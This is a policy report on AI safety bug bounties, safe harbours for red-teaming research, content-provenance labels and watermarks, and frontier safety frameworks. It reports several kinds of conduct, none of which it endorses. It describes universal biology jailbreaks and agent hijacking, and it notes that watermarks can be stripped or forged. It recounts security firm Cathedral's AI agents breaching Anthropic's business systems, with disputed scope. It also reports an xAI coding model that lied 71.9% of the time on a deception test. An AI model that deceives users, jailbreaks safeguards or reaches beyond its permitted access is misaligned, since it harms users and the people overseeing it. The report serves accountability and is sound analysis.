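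OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026, alongside its older security bug bounty. It covers AI agents that attackers hijack, leaks of OpenAI's confidential information and ways around account bans. For a hijacking to qualify, the attacker's text must take over the victim's agent at least 50% of the time. OpenAI (2026) still excludes general jailbreaks, such as those that only make the model rude or produce information easily found with a search engine.

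OpenAI may make an exception, case by case, and pay for another flaw that leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second condition restates the company's 2023 objection, so OpenAI still pays nothing for a flaw that nobody knows how to fix, however dangerous it is.

### OpenAI's biology bounty

OpenAI does pay for one kind of jailbreak, in a separate programme whose design deals with several of these problems. In August 2025 the company began taking applications to attack GPT-5. Entrants had to find a single prompt that would make the model answer ten questions on biological and chemical safety, starting from a fresh chat and without triggering moderation.

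OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to clear all ten questions with one prompt and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several, with smaller sums possible for partial success. The larger prize for a single prompt makes sense because somebody trying to make a weapon would need many answers, and one prompt that worked for every question would save them far more effort than a separate prompt for each.

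OpenAI also avoided most arguments over severity by fixing the questions in advance, because a prompt either produced all ten answers or did not. But the result concerns only those ten questions, in one field, on one model. Payment for a prompt that got nine answers would be at OpenAI's discretion, even if a biologist found the answers alarming.

OpenAI's program was much closer to invited red-teaming than to a bounty open to anyone. Participants joined by invitation or application. Applicants gave their name, affiliation, track record and a 150-word plan, and OpenAI wanted experience in red-teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk. Those it accepted signed a non-disclosure agreement covering every prompt, answer, finding and message. Applications closed on 15 September, and testing began the next day.

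In April 2026 OpenAI ran a similar bounty for GPT-5.5, with five questions instead of ten and the same top prize. On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) turned it into a standing private programme that would cover GPT-5.6 and later models. It doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 for both GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, although testing of GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July. Researchers can now apply at any time, but they still need OpenAI's approval and must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

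A standing programme improves on a contest that lasts a few weeks, because people keep inventing jailbreaks after a contest closes. The larger reward is harder to interpret. OpenAI may have raised it because universal jailbreaks had become scarcer, its models had become more dangerous, or too few skilled people were applying. In its July announcement, the company did not say whether anyone had won either of the earlier prizes.

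### Scope, price and secrecy compared

The table draws mainly on the evidence that the Future of Life Institute gathered up to 3 June 2026, with OpenAI's newer payment added.

| Developer | What it pays for | Top payment | What researchers may reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Universal jailbreaks on biology, in a private programme; security flaws | $35,000 for a jailbreak | That the private programme exists and that they are in it |
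| OpenAI | Universal jailbreaks on biology, in a private programme; agent hijacking and other abuse; security flaws | $50,000 for a jailbreak | No prompts, answers or findings from the biology programme |
| Google | Security and abuse flaws in AI products | $20,000 | Their findings, when they choose, after notice to Google |
| Meta | Privacy and security flaws in Meta AI, such as extraction of training data | $30,000 | Their findings, after a reasonable time for Meta to investigate |
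| xAI | Security flaws only | $20,000 | Their findings, once xAI has closed the report |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba | No public programme found | – | – |

Microsoft, which is not in the institute's index, opened a bounty for its Bing chatbot in October 2023 with a top award of $15,000. The program still excluded jailbreaks in the summer of 2024.

All the American developers in the table pay for reports of security flaws, and that practice looks like a norm, though they inherited it from the software industry. Paying for jailbreaks does not appear to be one, since only Anthropic and OpenAI run a standing programme for it, and both concentrate on biology. A researcher who finds a universal jailbreak for a different danger, such as hacking, can report it to either company, but neither advertises a reward for it. xAI gives an email address for such reports, as Anthropic does for those outside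 its private programme.

Meta's position is less clear than the table suggests. The Future of Life Institute praises the company in its summary for bounties that "cover catastrophic risk factors", but its detailed entry describes a programme limited to privacy and security. The detailed entry is probably more reliable, since it links to Meta's own published scope.

The institute found no Chinese programmes, but it looked for public bounties, and DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer its survey, so it could have missed a private one. These firms also release many open-weight models. Outsiders can attack these without asking permission or risking an account, but if there is no bounty, they lack a reason to tell the developer first.

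The strictest secrecy applies to the jailbreak programmes. Publishing a working biology jailbreak is dangerous while the model is still in use, but a company could disclose how many people tried, for how long and how many succeeded without revealing any prompts. Anthropic published these figures for its 2024 and 2025 tests. Without them, a reader can't tell whether a safeguard survived a serious attack or hardly anyone attacked it.

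The other published results contain little information about models. Meta says it has paid about $28 million in bounties, including roughly $2 million in 2026, but these totals cover all its products, from WhatsApp to headsets.

Researchers can also sell their findings to independent buyers such as 0DIN, a bounty started by Mozilla that covers several companies' models. Its price list, *Program Scope*, offers $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's guardrails and $15,000 for extracting its weights. The low price for a jailbreak suggests that ordinary ones are easy to find. A skilled researcher can earn perhaps fifty times as much from OpenAI, if OpenAI admits them to its bounty and they agree to keep quiet.

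### Researchers nobody invited

If a researcher tests a commercial model outside any programme, the developer may close their account, which ends the research, or take legal action. Developers' terms of service generally forbid attempts to get round safeguards, and American law makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation.

Security researchers have some protection from the second risk. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that it would stop bringing charges over good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main anti-hacking law. But Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy does not necessarily cover all AI research. Somebody checking whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, for example, may not be looking for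 a security flaw. The policy also does not stop companies from suing.

In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers remove both risks themselves by promising a safe harbour. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) recounts that they reviewed the policies of seven leading developers and found that none fully protected outside research. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal. The brief criticised companies for promising the White House that they would encourage outside reports while their own terms threatened the people who might make them.

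In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Longpre and colleagues propose two protections for good-faith research. A legal safe harbour would shield it from some liability, and under a technical safe harbour, companies would not use their terms of service to penalise researchers for it. Researchers would have to protect people's privacy and avoid causing harm, but they would keep their protection even if their findings embarrassed the company.

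The legal promise is the easier of the two for a developer to give, because the developer can decide whether to sue after learning who the person was and what they did. Decisions about account bans often have to be made faster. A monitoring system may receive identical messages from a researcher probing biology safeguards and a person who wants a weapon, and that person can claim to be a researcher. Developers could solve this by vetting researchers in advance, but they would then be choosing their own critics, as they do in invited testing. An outside body such as a university could do the vetting instead, which seems better, though somebody would have to pay for it and developers would have to accept its choices.

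On 20 January 2026, HackerOne launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard statement that any of its customers can adopt. Adopters promise to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if a third party takes action against them (HackerOne, 2026). The protection covers only AI systems that the adopter owns or controls.

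The wording matters because many companies' own promises are weaker. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a company should not decide alone whether somebody acted in good faith, and should not withdraw protection afterwards. Anthropic, by contrast, protects people who follow its rules in good faith, but judges this "in our sole determination". It presumes good faith in those who follow its guidelines, so most researchers are probably safe, but researchers most need protection when the company is angry with them.

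It is hard to tell which developers have adopted the AI version of HackerOne's safe harbour. HackerOne turns on the older version, for ordinary software, by default in new programmes, but companies have to opt in to the AI one. Adopters display a badge on their own HackerOne pages, and HackerOne's announcement named none of them. Anthropic is a customer, and the record of its old unpaid reporting programme, which Anthropic (2026) closed in May, lists the older safe harbour as in force. In the record of its current bounty, the field for the AI version is blank, which might mean that Anthropic declined it or only that nobody filled the field in. OpenAI runs its public bounties through a competitor, Bugcrowd, so it has no HackerOne page for them that could show a badge. No frontier developer had publicly confirmed adoption when the framework launched, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic replied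 to CyberScoop's request for comment.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic and Cathedral, a security start-up only months old, disagreed over the limits of permission to test. Cathedral announced on October 26 that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. Cathedral's four founders had worked at the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting office in the Trump administration.

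According to Cathedral's account, reported in Chowdhary's *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (2026), the agents went through sales, personnel and IT software supplied by other companies and never attacked Claude. This gave them access to salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with good research practice. Chowdhary writes that Cathedral ran the test under Anthropic's authorised programme for reporting flaws.

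Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had got into a limited set of systems. According to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026), Anthropic said that some customers' contact and account details were exposed, but that customers' conversations, source code and model weights were not. It accused Cathedral of breaking the bounty's rules, overstating the danger to national security and not disclosing all its testing. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic also told the Washington Post that Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before giving up and turning to a supplier's. If so, the 12-hour figure excludes the failed attempt. Anthropic added that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that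 it cut off access the same day.

The written rules favour Anthropic on scope. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes any system that a third party owns, operates or controls, "even where under an Anthropic domain". This exclusion is reasonable because Anthropic can't give strangers permission to break into another company's computers. Under the May 2026 bounty rules, however, Anthropic may pay $100 for a flaw that it gets a third party to fix, so it evidently expects some reports about other companies' products.

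It is harder to judge whether Cathedral looked at too much. Anthropic's rules allow a researcher to exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists, and forbid reading communications except by accident. Opening Slack messages about unreleased models seems hard to reconcile with those rules. Cathedral could reply that nobody takes a warning seriously until they see what an intruder could read. The answer depends on how many messages Cathedral opened and whether it kept copies, and neither company has published enough to settle that.

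Both companies had reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral, which investors value at $1.4 billion and at least three federal agencies have hired, sells security, so an alarming result is good advertising. Anthropic would like customers to see the intrusion as minor. But Anthropic admits that the agents got in, so the central fact is not in dispute.

When a company's bounty covers only its own systems, the rules that protect honest researchers also prevent them from testing its suppliers, which are a likely route of attack. A foreign intelligence service would ignore those limits. HackerOne's new safe harbour would not have helped Cathedral either, because it also covers only systems the adopter owns or controls. Anthropic would need its suppliers' consent as well as its own for researchers to test that route lawfully.

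## Labels that show where content came from

A developer has much less control over a label on a generated image than over its own bug bounty, because the image soon passes to other companies' software. The label is useful only if editing programs and social platforms preserve it and viewers understand it.

Developers mark what their systems generate with signed metadata, invisible watermarks and visible labels, and they often combine them.

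### Signed metadata

The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Its technical specification, *Content Credentials*, describes a procedure that works for both cameras and AI systems.

When a generator makes an image, its software writes statements about the image, such as which tool made it and that the tool used AI. It also computes a hash of the image, so that other software can detect any later change. The software lists the statements and the hash in a "claim" and signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that belongs to the signer, which is OpenAI for an image from ChatGPT. It then embeds the bundle in the file. Engineers call the bundle a manifest, and the coalition's everyday name for it is a Content Credential.

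To check the image, a program recomputes the hash and compares it with the signed one. It also checks the signature against the signer's certificate and looks up the certificate's issuer on a list that the coalition maintains. The coalition prefers existing technology to new inventions, so it uses the same type of certificate that websites use to prove their identity (C2PA, 2025).

An editing program that supports the standard adds a new manifest and keeps the old one. In principle, a viewer can then see that AI made a picture on Monday and somebody cropped it on Tuesday.

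A valid credential shows who signed the statements and that nobody has changed the file since, but not that the statements are true. A missing credential proves even less, because anyone can delete metadata, and a file that has lost its credential looks the same as one that never had one. The specification's partial remedy is to keep a copy of the credential in an online repository and find it through a watermark in the image or a fingerprint computed from it. This works only if somebody runs the repository and platforms search it.

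### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the picture itself, so it survives when software discards the metadata. Google launched its watermark, SynthID, in August 2023. It uses two neural networks trained together (Google DeepMind, 2023). One makes tiny changes to a finished picture, and the other looks for those changes later. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google had used it on more than ten billion images and video frames.

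A version of SynthID that Google offers to partners can hide 136 bits in an image, which is enough for an identifier but not for an editing history. Gowal and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested it on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of everyday change, such as compression, added noise and altered colours. They set the detector to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked images, and it found 99.98% of the marked ones, compared with 90.62% for the best rival system. When they combined several changes at full strength, SynthID found about 98% and the best rival 56%.

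These results are very good, but they come from the company that makes the product and mostly concern accidental damage. Someone who wants to remove a watermark can keep altering the image until the detector misses it, which is one reason to limit how often outsiders can query the detector. An attacker could also forge a watermark on a genuine photograph to discredit it. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and try to make attacks difficult and expensive.

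A platform that checked a billion unmarked photographs with a 0.1% error rate would wrongly flag about a million of them. Google can reduce these errors by setting a stricter threshold, but the detector would then miss more marked images. Google can also have the detector return no result in doubtful cases, but that would leave more marked images undecided.

A detector also finds only the watermarks it was built to look for. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, anyone can upload a file to Gemini and ask whether Google's AI made or altered it, but a "no" doesn't rule out another company's AI. When the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026, most could not identify AI-generated images, sound or video, even when they had made the content themselves (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before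 the US Midterms*).

### Visible labels

People can't see metadata or a well-made watermark, so somebody has to turn the signal into a label. A generator can print a logo on the picture, or a platform can display a notice beside it.

Logos are easy to remove. OpenAI put one on clips from its video app Sora in 2025, and websites that erased it soon appeared. Subscribers to the most expensive plan could download some clips without it. A platform's notice is harder for an uploader to remove, but the platform first has to find out that the content is synthetic. It can read the metadata, look for a watermark, or rely on the uploader to disclose it. The least reliable method is to use software that estimates from an image's appearance whether it is synthetic.

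### One image's route to a viewer

Suppose somebody asks ChatGPT for a realistic picture of a flooded town, brightens it in an editing program and posts it on a social platform.

OpenAI attaches a credential to pictures made with ChatGPT. Other tools may not, and even one company's products can differ. In October 2025, the version of OpenAI's Sora for software developers added neither a credential nor a logo. Whoever runs an open-weight model decides whether to mark its output.

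If the user then downloads the picture, the file includes the credential, but a screenshot is a new file without one. A robust watermark would probably survive in both.

If the editing program supports C2PA, it records the brightening and signs the new version. If it doesn't, the program may drop the credential or leave it attached to an image that no longer matches the signed hash, which makes the check fail. Heavy editing can also damage a watermark, and cropping can cut off a logo.

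Most platforms reprocess uploaded images, and many strip the metadata to save bandwidth and protect privacy. C2PA advises against removing credentials unless the platform replaces them with a link to a copy stored elsewhere. A platform could also read the credential before stripping it and show its own label. To do that, it needs software that can read the format the generator used, and its managers have to decide that users should see the result.

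The viewer may still miss the label if it appears only after a click. If the viewer saves the picture and posts it on another site, that site receives a file without a credential, even when the first platform labelled it well.

Even if the generator, the editing program, the platform and the viewer's screen each preserved the label 90% of the time, about a third of images would reach viewers without one. If the generator marked every image and the other three stayed at 90%, more than a quarter would still arrive unlabeled.

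### How labelling spread

Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded C2PA in 2021. None of them was then known mainly for generating images with AI, and the standard was at least as useful for showing that a photograph was genuine as for labelling AI images. The technical specification still uses a camera as its main example.

AI developers had a stronger reason to join C2PA after July 2023, when seven of them promised the White House that they would mark generated sound and images. Google joined its steering committee in February 2024, OpenAI in May, and Amazon and Meta in September. TikTok joined as an ordinary member in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that TikTok began attaching credentials to realistic content made with its own AI tools and said it would label uploads that carried credentials from elsewhere. By October 2025 the coalition listed hundreds of members. Twitter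 had also belonged, but its membership ended after Elon Musk bought the company and renamed it X.

Membership is weak evidence of adoption because the standard is voluntary. Meta, for example, has sat on the committee that oversees the standard without using it in all its products.

Meta also had difficulty wording its label. In the spring of 2024 it began labeling images "Made with AI" if their metadata indicated AI use. Photographers complained that the label appeared on real photographs after minor retouching, and in July the company changed it to "AI info". Hiebing, a marketing agency, calls the new wording more accurate because an editor may only have modified the content. The old label was accurate in that the retouching tools did use AI, but it didn't distinguish removing a speck of dust from generating a whole scene.

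The new wording avoids that false impression by telling people less. People have to open the label to learn what the AI did, and few seem to. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, Facebook users saw more than 360 million labelled items over 29 days in October 2024. Across all of Meta's apps, users interacted with the label on fewer than 6 million items, less than 2% of the number seen on Facebook alone.

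### The AI Elections Accord

More than 60 countries held national elections in 2024, which gave companies a reason to make a specific promise about deceptive content. On 16 February, at the Munich Security Conference, large technology companies agreed to take "reasonable precautions" against the use of AI to disrupt elections, according to *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024).

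The conference's page, *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*, lists 27 signatories. They include Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, TikTok, X and Stability AI, but not Midjourney. The accord covers AI-generated images, sound and video that deceptively imitate candidates or election officials, or that give voters false information about how to vote. The companies' eight commitments include developing tools such as watermarks, assessing their models for election risks and informing the public about their policies. The platforms promised only to "seek" to detect deceptive content and to respond "appropriately", so a platform that looked for such content and left it up could claim to have complied.

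A year later, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviewed what the companies said they had done. The companies had three chances to report: a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, an update on the accord's website that September, and a request from the Brennan Center in December. About 85% of them gave the senator some information. Fewer than half reported on the website, and only 12 answered the Brennan Center. Across the three, the companies that replied addressed an average of 66.4% of the commitments.

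The reviewers rated each company on each commitment and accepted its claims without checking them, so a good rating means only that the company described specific actions. A bad rating is also ambiguous. The Brennan Center's appendix, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), explains that "not met" included cases where the company had provided no information. In 65.5% of "not met" ratings, the company had not submitted a report. Anthropic was rated "not met" on public education because its letter to the senator covered seven other commitments but not that one.

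Some replies contained little that could be checked. X told the senator that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but did not explain what they did. Google's reply was much more specific and mentioned a €25 million contribution to media literacy and fact-checking. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok, ElevenLabs and LG AI Research were the only signatories to answer all three times.

The Brennan Center blames the design of the accord, which set no common measures of progress and gave outsiders no right to audit. It also acknowledges that there is no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation changed the result of any major election. The companies could deserve some credit for that, but nobody can tell how much, because the danger may have been smaller than people feared.

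The accord also had a date in its title. In June 2026 the election-security group Verified Voting (2026) asked technology companies to commit to a version for future elections and to label AI content. That October, senior Democrats in Congress accused technology companies of "backsliding" on election security, according to *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Campaigners and opposition politicians have reasons to complain before an election, but they would have had little need to ask for a new commitment if the old one had clearly still applied.

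### Marks on images from 50 generators

*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) provides the best measurement of what generators themselves do to label content. The researchers chose 50 popular image systems from search results, Apple's app store and Hugging Face. They made at least two images with each system, one of "a PhD student" and one deliberate fake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then read each company's documentation, examined the code where it was public, and checked the images for metadata, C2PA credentials and the two watermarks they could find detectors for.

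Nineteen of the 50 systems (38%) used some machine-readable mark, and five of those marked only some of their images. Twelve used metadata, but only five used C2PA's signed version. Visible labels were rarer. Four systems (8%) always added one, and another five added one that users could remove, in some cases by paying.

The share that marked their images varied widely between kinds of company. Eight of the ten companies that ran their own models on their own sites did so, compared with six of the 15 products that openly used another company's model and three of the 15 that did not name the model they used. Two of the ten systems hosted on Hugging Face marked their images.

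| System | Machine-readable mark | Visible label on every image | Elections accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | C2PA credential | No | Signed |
| Adobe Firefly | C2PA credential | Yes | Signed |
| Google Gemini | Watermark and ordinary metadata | No | Signed |
| xAI's Grok | Ordinary metadata | No | X signed, xAI did not |
| Midjourney | Ordinary metadata | No | Not signed |
| Stability AI's DreamStudio | Watermark | No | Signed |
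| Stable Diffusion, through Hugging Face's test page | None found | No | Stability AI signed |
| FLUX.1-dev, through Hugging Face's test page | None found | No | Not signed |

xAI and Midjourney did mark their images, then, but in the way that is easiest to lose. Without a signature, anybody can also change the metadata or write false metadata without leaving a trace. Neither company had signed the White House commitments on labelling, so they were not breaking a promise, and it is a little surprising that they marked anything. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that large companies have selfish reasons to do so, such as keeping generated images out of the data they use to train their next models.

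Whether images from an open-weight model are labeled depends largely on who runs the model. Stability AI put a watermark on images from its own website, but the researchers could find none on images they made with its models through Hugging Face. Mistral's Le Chat attached C2PA credentials to images from a FLUX model, while images from FLUX.1-dev on Hugging Face had no label. The developers of both model families had published code for adding a watermark, but other people could leave it out. Developers could instead train a model to produce images that already contain a watermark, so that people would have to remove it deliberately. Meta has worked on such a method, but a determined user can retrain an open-weight model to remove the watermark, so the method would mainly label images made by people who never thought about labels.

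The 38% is probably a slight underestimate, because a company could have used a secret watermark that the researchers couldn't detect. Some images may also have lost their metadata when the researchers saved them from sites without a download button. The figure gives a small app as much weight as ChatGPT, so it doesn't show what share of all generated images carried a mark.

### What the platforms showed

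Labels attached to a file can be lost when it is uploaded to a social platform. In October 2025, for the Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with Sora, confirmed that it had a C2PA credential and posted it on eight large platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, and viewers had to open the description to see the notice. It called the video "altered or synthetic" without mentioning AI.

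That test used a single clip, so it can't show how often platforms fail. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test the same month. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI-generated images or video on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. All five platforms had promised to label such content, but they correctly labelled 169 of the posts, or about a third. Pinterest did best, labelling 55%. TikTok labelled only the videos made with its own tool, and Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

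Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Every platform except Instagram had improved.

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | What it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | All content from OpenAI and Google, none from Meta |
| Pinterest | 67% | Content from OpenAI and Meta, but not Google |
| YouTube | About 50% | All content from OpenAI, none from Meta |
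| TikTok | About a third | None from Meta |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | Some images from Meta |

The third column comes from IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, which explained many of the failures. OpenAI and Google use C2PA credentials to record that an image is AI-generated, but they follow different versions of the standard. Meta records this in ordinary photo metadata, in a field that IPTC designed. LinkedIn reads C2PA credentials but not the IPTC field, while Instagram reads only the field. Pinterest reads both but can't interpret Google's more complex credentials. LinkedIn and Pinterest therefore each missed one of the three generators, which would account for their identical scores.

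So Google can mark an image correctly and Instagram can check it as designed, but the viewer still sees no label. Both companies have representatives on C2PA's steering committee. IPTC recommends that generators write the information in both formats. This would promote IPTC's own standard, but it also seems an easy and sensible fix.

Incompatible formats only partly explain the missing labels. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helped to build C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the credentials but sometimes use them only internally. A platform may worry that a prominent label will annoy the people who post, as Meta's label did, or make viewers less interested. During both audits, labelling was mandatory in China but still voluntary in California and the European Union. Neither the platforms' promises nor their seats on the committee had been enough to make them show the label.

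YouTube has since made its labels easier to see. In May 2026 it announced that it would automatically label videos with significant AI content if their creators had not disclosed it. The label appears above the description on long videos and over the picture on short ones, according to eMarketer's *YouTube's automatic AI labels test creator, advertiser trust*. Creators can dispute a label unless they used YouTube's own AI tools or the file has C2PA metadata showing that AI made all of it, so YouTube evidently trusts a signed credential more than its own detection software.

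Companies have been slower to release public detectors, which let people check a file for themselves. The European Broadcasting Union's news service noted that Meta and TikTok had introduced detectors in recent months (EBU, 2026). In August 2026, just after laws in California and the European Union began to require such tools, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS examined 13 companies that generate images, video or sound. They found no dedicated public detector at seven of them. Only one of the detectors they did find recognised every image from its own company's generator.

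### What people make of a label

A label may not do what its designers intended even if it reaches the viewer, but there is some evidence that labels work in the simplest sense. Research by Dilrukshi Gamage and Arosha Bandara, cited by the Washington Post, found that labelling content as AI-generated effectively informed people that it was fake.

But readers tend to confuse "AI-generated" with "false". In experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed in 2024 that people were less willing to believe a headline labelled as AI-generated, whether it was true or false and whether a person or AI had written it. Participants mostly assumed that AI had written the headline without human supervision. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. It may differ for pictures, but it suggests that photographers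 on Meta's platforms were right to worry about a label on honest work.

The opposite mistake is to treat everything without a label as real. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found something close to this in 2020 when they attached fact-checkers' warnings to some false news headlines. People who saw the warnings judged the remaining false headlines to be more accurate than people who saw no warnings did. AI labels may work differently, because a viewer who rarely sees one may not draw any conclusion from its absence. Maurice Jakesch, a social scientist whom IPTC quotes, says only that incomplete labelling "may have unexpected consequences" for trust online.

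If the effect does carry over, labeling most AI images could make the unlabeled ones more believable. Few people will rely on labels when platforms label almost nothing, but when platforms label two-thirds of AI images, viewers have better grounds to trust the rest, and that trust extends to deceptive images from open-weight models that don't add labels. People who set out to deceive are also the most likely to strip a label or choose a generator that doesn't add one. Labels are therefore probably most useful for preventing confusion when somebody shares a striking picture without knowing or caring how it was made.

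Pennycook's team found that when they also marked some true headlines as verified, the unmarked false ones no longer gained credibility. The equivalent for images would be to put credentials on genuine photographs, as C2PA's founders intended and some camera makers now do. People would then have less reason to assume that an unmarked picture was real, but they might also begin to doubt genuine photographs from older phones, or from witnesses who remove metadata to protect themselves. Bandara described the extreme case to the Post as a "potential dystopia" in which nobody trusts a picture until somebody has authenticated it.

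## Safety frameworks and their revision

In a safety framework, a developer makes promises about models it has not built yet, before it knows what keeping them will require. Several developers have since found out, and more than half of all developers with a framework have rewritten theirs at least once.

### The parts of a framework

Developers begin a safety framework by identifying a threat, such as a terrorist who uses a chatbot to make a biological weapon. They then set a capability threshold, the abilities a model would need for the threat to become serious, and choose tests to show whether a model has reached it. Each threshold comes with required safeguards, usually filters against misuse and security against theft of the model's weights. A complete framework also specifies what the company will do if a model crosses the threshold before the safeguards are ready. The company might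 stop training, withhold the model or allow temporary measures.

The industry calls such rules "if-then commitments". Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a developer should state how much risk it will accept, as a probability and severity of harm, before choosing safeguards. Otherwise its choice of safeguards determines how much risk it accepts, and outsiders have no stated limit against which to judge that choice.

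The first threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) addresses the threat of chemical or biological weapons of a kind that already exists. A model reaches the threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

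The policy does not specify which test is decisive, because Anthropic thinks it is too early to give that detail. The tests have been hard to interpret. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But a model can pass those tests without being able to guide a novice through real laboratory work. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models are available by the time such trials end. Anthropic had switched on the required safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution.

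Anthropic calls these safeguards ASL-3 protections, after the "AI Safety Levels" in its earlier policies. They include filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, controls on which trusted customers may bypass the filters, red-teaming, bug bounties and security measures. Anthropic also recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its model or stealing the weights. Anthropic expects to meet this standard, but offers no guarantee against attackers who keep adapting.

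If the safeguards fall short, Anthropic commits under version 3.4 not to weaken its protections over time and to publish updates. Under version 2.2, in force until February 2026, the company had promised to pause training any comparable or stronger model until it had the required security, and to delete a model's weights in some circumstances.

### Twelve frameworks after Seoul

The idea came partly from outside the companies. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, developed and promoted it with METR in 2023, as he recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He expected companies to work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing their own standards. He also hoped lawmakers would find it easier to require what companies already did.

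Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and now writes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI did, but Google DeepMind took somewhat longer. It published its first version on 17 May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's and a few days before the Seoul summit.

At Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish a framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every public version of these documents, and the dates suggest the deadline mattered. Naver and Magic published their first frameworks in the summer of 2024. No other company published its first until February 2025, when Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Cohere all did so within nine days. Nvidia followed a week later, bringing the total to twelve companies.

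xAI met the deadline only in form. Gallagher describes its February document as a draft made up largely of placeholders, and the fuller version arrived in August, six months late. Six of the original sixteen signatories have no framework in Zhu's collection at all: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu AI. They may have internal policies, but they had promised to publish.

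Stelling and colleagues at the risk-management group SaferAI scored all twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%, so a large part of the shortfall is not due to unsolved science. The gap between the median and this combined best score was widest for governance, at 20% versus 75%. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

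These scores describe documents, so a careful company with a thin framework would do badly. SaferAI also helped write the standard it used for scoring, and nuclear operators had decades to develop theirs. The most important finding here depends less on the scoring: companies used phrases such as "may consider" for their most drastic steps, including pausing, and measured risk with words such as "severe" and "acceptable", so outsiders often can't tell whether a company has broken its promises.

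### Disputes at OpenAI and xAI

In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself the option to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The usual argument for such a clause is that withholding a dangerous ability protects hardly anyone once people can get it elsewhere.

METR's original proposal allowed for this exception before OpenAI adopted it, but expected a company that used it to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own development was no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy had an exception for an "extreme emergency", which the company widened in October 2024. In September 2025 Google DeepMind also began to consider risk relative to competitors in its decisions. Stelling and colleagues warn that every company's standards could fall as each responds reasonably to the one before.

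xAI's August 2025 framework was easier to check than most because it contained a number. The company would deploy a system only if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts what it believes when somebody puts it under pressure. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time. The independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman noticed the discrepancy in xAI's own documents. He told The Information that the company was violating its policy "and trying to do so quietly".

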